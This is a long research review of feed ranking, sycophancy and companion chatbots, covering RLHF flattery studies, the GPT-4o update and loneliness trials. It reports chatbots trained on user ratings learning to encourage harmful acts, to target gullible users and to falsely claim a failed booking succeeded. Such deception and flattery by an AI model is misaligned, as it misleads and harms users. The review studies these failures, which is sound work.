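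Staying on a platform is a user's best choice as long as her friends stay, so a time limit on her own phone wouldn't solve her problem. She isn't responding to an exaggerated cue or failing to control herself. A site that showed plain text in time order could trap people in the same way. Bursztyn and colleagues give luxury brands as another example, because people without them may lose status.

Someone who stays up alone until two in the morning watching videos their friends have never heard of has a problem with self-control rather than a social trap. They would delete the app if they could keep themselves from reinstalling it, whether or not anyone else used it. Researchers could separate the two cases by offering people both a block on their own phone and a block on everyone's. Being willing to pay only for the block on everyone's phones suggests a social trap, while being willing to pay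 for a block on one's own suggests a problem with self-control. Many people may have both problems, since friends who overuse an app also make it harder to leave.

### Longer tests and direct questions

Companies sometimes correct for the appeal of bad content on their own, because such content can drive users away. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold and colleagues at Google found that people who had seen poor search advertisements became less likely to click on later ones, an effect that short tests did not detect. When Google took this into account, it halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

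Cunningham and colleagues collected similar cases from feeds. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks. After three months, they watched more than a comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse experiment by removing some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than other users. If the companies had tested these changes for only two weeks, both would have made the wrong decision.

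These cases weaken the argument's fourth premise, because people turned away from the worse content and the companies could detect it. But people with a strong habit may keep returning to something they would rather give up, so long tests are better at catching content that drives people away than content that holds them against their wishes. In 2012, for example, YouTube changed its goal from clicks to clicks and viewing time combined. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run. The new goal corrected for misleading titles, but a series of videos that people watch on impulse would still score well on viewing time and return visits.

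Companies can also ask users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already doing so. Since few people answer, the companies train models to predict everyone else's replies. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In a later test, adding predictions of which posts people would dismiss or dislike reduced the spread of inflammatory posts by 8–10% and raised the share of posts judged worth people's time.

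The predictions are poor, however. At one platform, their correlation with actual answers was typically about 0.2. People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. Most answers come right after reading and cover one post, not a whole evening of reading.

None of these changes had much effect on people's lives in general. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. Small experiments can easily miss effects of that size. A small average can also hide a larger effect on a minority. Videos about dieting, for instance, may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

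### Rulings on addictive design

Courts and regulators have begun to act on feed design, although researchers still disagree. In March 2026, in the American case *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, according to Allcott and colleagues' brief. Thousands of other lawsuits make similar claims. Such a verdict means that the plaintiff's case met the legal standard on the evidence in court, but it doesn't measure how many users are addicted. The main diagnostic manual of American psychiatry does not list social media addiction as a disorder.

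The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to deal with the risks they create. On February 6, 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok. It said infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos as the user moves down the page, could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok's parent company could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings false and promised to challenge them.

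The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram in July, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the features at issue, which include infinite scroll, autoplaying videos, notifications and personalized recommendations. Only personalized recommendations depend on ranking. A company could keep its ranking formula and remove the other three features. Removing them one at a time in an experiment would show how much each adds to the time people wish they hadn't spent.

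## Chatbots trained on human approval

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can write almost anything, so a search through its possible replies is more likely to find exaggerated stimuli. RLHF selects for approval, whereas casinos and social media companies select mainly for engagement. The best-documented result of selecting for approval so far is sycophancy.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Its results are now historical, because the assistants date from 2023 or before. They gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it, and harsher feedback if the user claimed to dislike it. When users questioned its answers, one early version of Claude wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Another assistant's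 accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

To find out whether raters had encouraged chatbots to agree with users, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human choices. They had a language model compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used the features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. No single feature changed those chances by more than about 6 percentage points. When people had to choose between a correction and a well-written reply that confirmed the user's mistake, they tended to choose the correction, but not reliably.

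A chatbot should agree with a user who is right, so a preference for agreement isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. It uses a language model to grade how strongly each answer in three datasets of human choices validates the user.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
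|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and trailed by 2 points in Community Alignment. How much raters reward flattery evidently depends on who they are, what they are rating and what instructions they are given.

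A weak preference among raters can produce a strong habit in a chatbot. If raters prefer agreeable answers 59% of the time, the usual formula gives those answers a lead of 0.36 points in the reward model's score. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are agreeable and the two halves differ in no other way. Training should raise the agreeable share to 59% if the penalty for straying from the starting model is β = 1, and to 97% if β = 0.1. This can happen without anything pushing the raters' own response to agreement beyond its natural level.

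People can also mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF can teach models to mislead raters on factual and coding questions, making answers more convincing but no more correct. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats this as one case of feedback gaming, a broader problem in which a model earns good ratings by harmful means.

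### Training on simulated users

Companies have to pay raters, but they can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free. Williams and colleagues studied what could happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on these user ratings. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and perhaps unethical, so they used language models to simulate the users.

The researchers started with a small version of Llama 3, a model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, who rated the conversations. Training then made highly rated kinds of reply more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely. They built four environments with about 128,000 different openings.

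| Environment | Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user badly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
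| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user's good mood after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. The chatbot could find this behaviour only through random variation in its replies, and its earlier safety training discouraged it. Larger models from Google showed the same pattern. This is good evidence for the second premise, that a search guided only by reactions finds whatever produces them. But it is weak evidence of how often real people reward such replies, because the researchers set up the simulated users to reward them. They also describe the advice environment as unrealistic.

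In a more plausible version of the therapy environment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and sensible advice to everyone else. It did this even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it could use other clues.

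A chatbot can give each user a different answer, unlike a slot machine, which is the same for everyone. Suppose an encouraging reply raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 50 percentage points among 2% of users and lowers it by 50 points among the rest. If the chatbot gives this reply to everyone, its overall thumbs-up rate falls by 48 points. If it gives the reply only to the 2%, the rate rises by 1 point. Training would favour the second strategy, and a company that looked only at the overall rate would see a small improvement.

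The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. Second, they used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking environment, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

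Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed much of the problem. Training on exploitable ratings often left scores unchanged, and the version with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding the safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer. Asking the chatbot to write out its reasoning first didn't help either, because it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

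### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when chatbots compete for customers, voters and followers. They trained small Llama and Qwen models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by a single language model, said which they preferred, and training made messages like the majority's choice more likely. A second method also trained the models to predict what the simulated people would say about the messages.

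The table gives results for the second method. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
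| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen. Their headline result for sales combines a 6.3% gain from one training method with a 14% rise in deception from the other.

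The simulated audience can't show how real people would react, but in one check El and Zou showed people pairs of sales pitches by Llama. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), so the skill had carried over from simulated to real customers. False claims can't explain most of the gain, because they had become more common by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Neither the false claims nor the lies about bookings are supernormal stimuli. One pitch written after training described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. A customer who wants silicone and believes the pitch is responding normally to false information. So is someone who gives a thumbs-up because the chatbot falsely says it has booked the flight.

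### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, notes that users soon complained that it was obsequious. OpenAI monitored early use and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

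OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail on May 2. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. It also thinks the ratings probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

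Before its release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their hands-on testing didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among those it used to approve releases. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

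The episode fits the argument well, since flattery increased after OpenAI added a measure of approval, and a test based on approval failed to detect the increase. But OpenAI made several changes at once, has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings, and called its own explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI corrected this mistake within days, far faster than warblers can evolve a defence against cuckoos. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over behavioural problems even when user tests look good. But extreme changes are the easiest to notice. Users might never complain about an update that made ChatGPT only slightly more flattering, and several such updates could add up.

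### What agreeable advice does to people

Measuring how much chatbots flatter people requires a standard for how often they should agree. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 chatbots with people. On general requests for advice, human advisers affirmed what the user had done in 39% of cases, and the chatbots did so about 47% more often. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but the chatbots took the writer's side in 51% of them. The human standard is debatable, because popular Reddit replies and newspaper columnists may be blunter than a friend would be.

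Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, people read about a quarrel and imagined being the person the forum had judged wrong. In the second, they discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, some people got a chatbot that took their side and others got one that didn't. The table shows the differences on a seven-point scale.

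| Effect of the agreeable chatbot | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People nevertheless rated the agreeable chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may be one reason people were less willing to make amends.

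This is good evidence that approval and benefit can diverge in the weaker sense, since most people with a quarrel to settle would probably have been better off with the other chatbot. It doesn't show that they diverge in the stronger sense, because no group went without a chatbot, and people who merely brood on a quarrel might also become more convinced that they are right. The experiments also measured what people intended to do and didn't check whether they apologized.

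Hall and Hart (2026) added a comparison with an ordinary chatbot. Lee (2026) describes their experiment in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "People are the ones who choose agreeable AI"). In the experiment, 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

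Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, not what they knew or whether they made better decisions. Even so, the result suggests an easy improvement. A company that asks people how much they enjoyed a conversation will favour the validating chatbot, but it may favour the challenging one if it asks how much they learned. Both questions measure approval, and the company can ask the same person both at the same time.

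### Ratings of risky conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in real use. Working with Anthropic, they had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values.

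Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The risk of false beliefs came mostly from sycophantic agreement and much less from invented facts. In some of the worst conversations, users suspected that others were watching or persecuting them, and Claude agreed with them over 30 to 50 exchanges or more.

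The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't prove that users preferred the risky replies, since nobody knows how they would have rated more careful ones. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

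Ratings depended on whether people noticed the harm. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, for instance because the words didn't sound like their own. Conversations in which people had acted against their values in this way received far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But when users had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average. This bears on the fourth premise because ratings can correct for harm that people recognize, but someone who now believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to rate the chatbot lower for confirming it.

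### Does more optimization mean more flattery?

If the limit reading is right, sycophancy should grow as developers optimize harder for approval. Two tests with Anthropic's own reward models give this prediction little support. In 2023 Sharma, Tong and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2. As they optimized harder, some forms of sycophancy became more common and others less so. However, the selected answers were less truthful than those chosen by a version of the reward model prompted to favour truth.

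Sharma, McCain and colleagues ran a similar test on a newer model, using 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. They generated 32 replies to each conversation and had a reward model pick one from a growing number of them. The chosen reply was disempowering about as often when the reward model had more replies to pick from.

The conversations were designed to produce disempowering replies, so a reward model that strongly favoured such replies would have had many to choose from. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that this reward model did not strongly favour them. But Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so the test provides little evidence about optimizing for users' ratings alone. A search through 32 replies is also short, and it would usually miss a cue that appears in only one reply in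 1,000.

### Usefulness, dislike of flattery and remedies

Approval training made chatbots far more useful. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. That preference is itself a measure of approval, but the models trained with RLHF also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a given text. People can often tell whether an answer to requests like these is good, and when they can, approval is a fair guide to benefit.

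Many people also dislike flattery. Users complained about the GPT-4o update, and the raters in Community Alignment often marked down unwarranted agreement. Both facts count against the idea that people can't resist praise.

Developers can reduce sycophancy too, and even a simple instruction may help. Lee describes a test of eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with users who had delusions; no real patients took part. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, and adding a self-check before each reply raised the reduction to 77%.

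Differences between chatbots also suggest that sycophancy is avoidable. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. Of seven models, the most resistant affirmed the statement in 0.08% of responses and the least resistant in 12.3%.

Better ratings wouldn't remove all sycophancy, because some of it has other sources. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. They also trained a small model using a language model as the judge instead of people. When the judge's instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the instructions played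 those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect. When values were chosen at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it.

Hall and Hart's participants were less keen to return to the chatbot that challenged them, so even if such a chatbot works as a remedy, a company that adopts it on its own may lose users to a more agreeable rival. Yudkowsky made the same point about game makers who stop short of the most addictive design.

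### Supernormal praise or an ordinary bias?

Calling a chatbot's praise supernormal requires evidence that people respond to it more strongly than to its natural counterpart, praise from another person. None of these experiments made that comparison. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, as did Hall and Hart. Their participants preferred more agreement, just as people ordinarily prefer more of something they like.

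People have always liked to hear that they are right, and this ordinary bias explains most of the evidence. A modest preference for agreement, combined with strong optimization, is enough to produce a chatbot that nearly always agrees.

The strongest argument that chatbots are a supernormal stimulus rests on how often they agree, rather than on the strength of any one compliment. A chatbot can agree at every turn for hours, at any hour, while a friend gets tired, changes the subject and sometimes objects. Similarly, a cuckoo chick gets more food by calling faster than a whole brood of warblers. Whether people respond more strongly to this constant agreement than to a devoted friend is unknown, and the answer may depend on weeks of use rather than one conversation.

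An experiment that varies the amount of praise could settle part of the question. Researchers would first need to establish the natural range of praise by collecting what friends, teachers and editors say about work like the participants' own. They could then write several versions of one reply, all with the same advice, but with praise ranging from none to far more than any friend would give. Each participant would receive one version at random and rate it.

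If ratings kept rising well beyond the natural range, praise would resemble loudness, and its strongest versions would be supernormal stimuli. If ratings peaked within the range and then fell, people would have an ordinary taste for praise. A peak slightly beyond the range would resemble the small shifts that researchers find with colour. With seven doses of praise and about 1,600 ratings of each, the researchers could probably detect a difference between neighbouring doses as small as a tenth of the usual spread in ratings.

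Half of the participants in the experiment should bring good work and half poor work, because people may enjoy strong praise only when they can believe it. Some should receive the same words from a person, and others should learn beforehand that the chatbot praises everyone. If this last group's response largely disappeared, the praise had worked by misinforming people about their work. If the response persisted, the praise would work even on people who know it means nothing, making it more like the striped rod that gull chicks peck. Repeating the test on later days would show whether novelty had contributed.

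The researchers should also record what people do next, such as whether they fix the flaws in their work. Even if ratings peaked at moderate praise, that much could make the café owner overlook the warning about tax. The shape of the curve would matter most under stronger optimization. If ratings peak, a chatbot trained on them should settle near that level of praise however long it is trained, but if they keep rising, each improvement in the search would make the flattery stronger.

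## Chatbots used for company over weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the proposed test of graded praise, but varied a chatbot's friendliness instead (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They followed people for a month, long enough to detect effects that an immediate rating would miss. They first surveyed a representative sample of British adults and found that a third had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly to general assistants such as ChatGPT.

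### Setting the dose of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues wanted to control how much a chatbot showed relationship-seeking behaviour, by which they meant humour, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and confiding in the user more over time. Written instructions control this behaviour only roughly, and users can override them by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. The researchers therefore changed the model's internal activity directly.

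A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer before it chooses each word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer:

new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues found the vector using about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The multiplier λ sets how strongly the vector is applied. At 1 the chatbot is at its warmest, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is cold and formal. In a preliminary test, 297 people found the chatbot steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent.

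For the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one of five doses between −1 and 1. Participants talked to the chatbot, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten stayed to the end. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later.

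The vector that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of what people liked or disliked may therefore have been flattery.

### A peak at moderate friendliness

Participants rated each conversation on scales from 0 to 100. They found the two friendlier versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the two colder ones, but no more helpful. Ratings were highest at a dose of 0.5 and lower at 1.

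This evidence suggests that preference for relationship-seeking peaks at a moderate level, as with colour, rather than continuing to rise, as with loudness. A chatbot trained on ratings should therefore settle at moderate warmth. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, still below the peak.

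However, the peak may vary with the chatbot and the user rather than being a fixed feature of human taste. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at high doses to the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that reminisces about its childhood may put people off because the story is plainly false, and warmth without such claims might keep pleasing them at higher doses. Steering each behaviour separately would show which one causes the drop. A more capable model than Llama 3.1 might also be more convincing at a high dose. And the curve is an average across users, so a chatbot that adjusted its warmth to each user could use a higher dose with those who like more.

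The study also does not show whether the favourite dose was supernormal, because its scale for λ runs from a cold chatbot to a warm one and does not mark how warmly a friend would behave.

Several signs of attachment peaked at the same dose as the ratings. At 0.5, people were most inclined to see the chatbot as a friend and to want AI company in the future. The peak in ratings offers limited protection, because an optimizer that stopped there would stop about where attachment was strongest. Belief that AI systems really are conscious kept rising with the dose, although most people still thought they are not.

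### How liking and attachment changed

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points a session, a total of only about 3 points out of 100. Ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19 points a session, which accounted for about half of the narrowing. A company that compared the versions after one conversation, as developers usually do when they collect preferences, would overestimate the lasting advantage of friendliness nearly threefold.

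Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Users of friendlier versions were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness grew by about 2 points a week at all doses, slightly faster at higher ones, while people felt less and less understood. After four weeks, users of the friendlier versions also scored 5.8 points higher on interest in seeking AI company in the future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

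Kirk and colleagues interpret this as participants wanting the chatbot more without liking it more, as happens in addiction. The evidence for that is suggestive but thin. Their main measure of wanting was one question about sadness, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People may be sad when something ends without wanting to use it more. The researchers also paid participants to talk on a fixed schedule, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have opened the chatbot more often by choice.

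In one behavioural measure, participants could spend a little extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies. Participants weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to the friendlier versions as a group than to the colder ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness.

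The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends. For 23%, attachment rose while liking fell, the pattern expected as dependence develops. For 14%, liking rose while attachment did not. They estimate that giving 23 people a friendlier version instead of a colder one would put one more person in the first group. But trends based on four weekly answers are noisy, so some people would fall into each group by chance.

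After a month, people who used friendlier and colder versions of the chatbot had the same emotional health, to within about 0.05 standard deviations. Their social health, which covered loneliness and contact with friends and family, didn't detectably differ either. Friendlier conversations lifted people's mood slightly more at the time, but this effect faded. Because the trial assigned levels of friendliness at random, it shows that friendliness won higher ratings without making people measurably better off. It can't show whether either version was better than no chatbot, since everyone in the trial used one.

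People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. The emotional conversations didn't necessarily do harm, because compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the politics group had improved and the emotional group hadn't changed. The comparison with one-time users wasn't randomized, though.

### Who ends up lonelier

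People who use chatbots for company tend to be worse off than people who use them for other things, but they may have been worse off to begin with. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their favourite character with words such as friend or partner.

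Users who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people with partners. It was wider among those who used the app intensively or were more willing to confide in it, but neither pattern held when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions of the relationship. Overall, intensive use was associated with higher well-being in the survey, perhaps because the measure of intensity included feelings such as pride in using the app.

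All of these findings are correlations from a single survey, and Zhang and colleagues say causation could run in either direction. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from the app. Reverse causation is especially plausible for the link between confiding and lower well-being. In the chats that 237 users shared, 61% of the most revealing conversations dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. People in that state already have more to confide and lower well-being before they start chatting.

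PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* describes research that followed people over time. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and that use seemed to lead to more loneliness later. But more chatbot use didn't predict a later decline in social connection. The researchers called their analysis exploratory.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial that MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

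The most widely repeated finding from this trial is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum. For example, someone whose best friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for longer.

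The assigned voice affected how long people used ChatGPT, with averages of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice, 5.6 for the neutral one and 4.4 for text. Its effect on loneliness is harder to determine. At equal minutes of use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than people who typed, while people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. But because the voice changed how many minutes people used, the groups compared at equal minutes may differ in ways that random assignment would otherwise have balanced. Loneliness also fell slightly overall, but the study had no group that didn't use ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was responsible. Fang and colleagues mention holidays as another possible cause.

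Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a comparison with no chatbot at all in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to lose access to more than thirty AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Their mood and wider psychological well-being did not change measurably during the block. Two weeks after it ended, the loneliness gap between the groups was 0.16 SD among the 442 participants who answered a final survey.

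This is causal evidence that regular use of AI assistants can leave people a little lonelier, but exaggerated friendliness may not be the cause. For 84% of participants, the most frequent use was practical, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that while AI was blocked, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked an AI. A dull chatbot that answered questions well could reduce human contact in the same way. Participants also knew that they had given up AI and may have made a point of seeing people.

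### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots also help people, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Over a week of daily use, people got relief each time, but the relief didn't build up. Even brief relief can matter a great deal to someone who has nobody else to talk to. In a six-week study of students, an app designed to support well-being improved it compared with no app. In a survey of users of Replika, a popular companion app, 3% said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

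De Freitas argues that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects", which draw unusually strong attachment because they are always available, validate people's feelings and don't seem to judge them. This resembles the idea of a supernormal stimulus, but comparisons with human relationships give it mixed support. Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to a close friend or anyone else except a family member, but ChatGPT users felt less close to it than to any of the people they were asked about. Replika users chose a companion app and kept using it, so their answers may reflect the kind of person who stays more than how the app would affect other people.

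Chatbots did no better than people in two experiments that compared them. In one, the chatbot did as well as a stranger. In the other, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, though people in the human group had first met briefly face to face, which may have helped. Neither experiment tested how strongly people wanted to come back, and a chatbot might still beat a person on that measure.

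### Training for return visits

Some companies have trained companion chatbots directly on engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example at Chai, a companion app, using a model that is now very old. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and a reward model chose which to send. The reward model was trained on millions of earlier conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking, whether they would press a button to get a different reply, or both. Chai tested each version of the reward model on separate groups of new users for a month and compared these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

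| What the reward model looked for | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most increased retention less than the others did. Avoiding replies that users rejected was better for retention, so the search partly rewarded quality as users judged it. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Zo, an older chatbot. Its users with the longest conversations tended to have fewer of them, though this is only a correlation.

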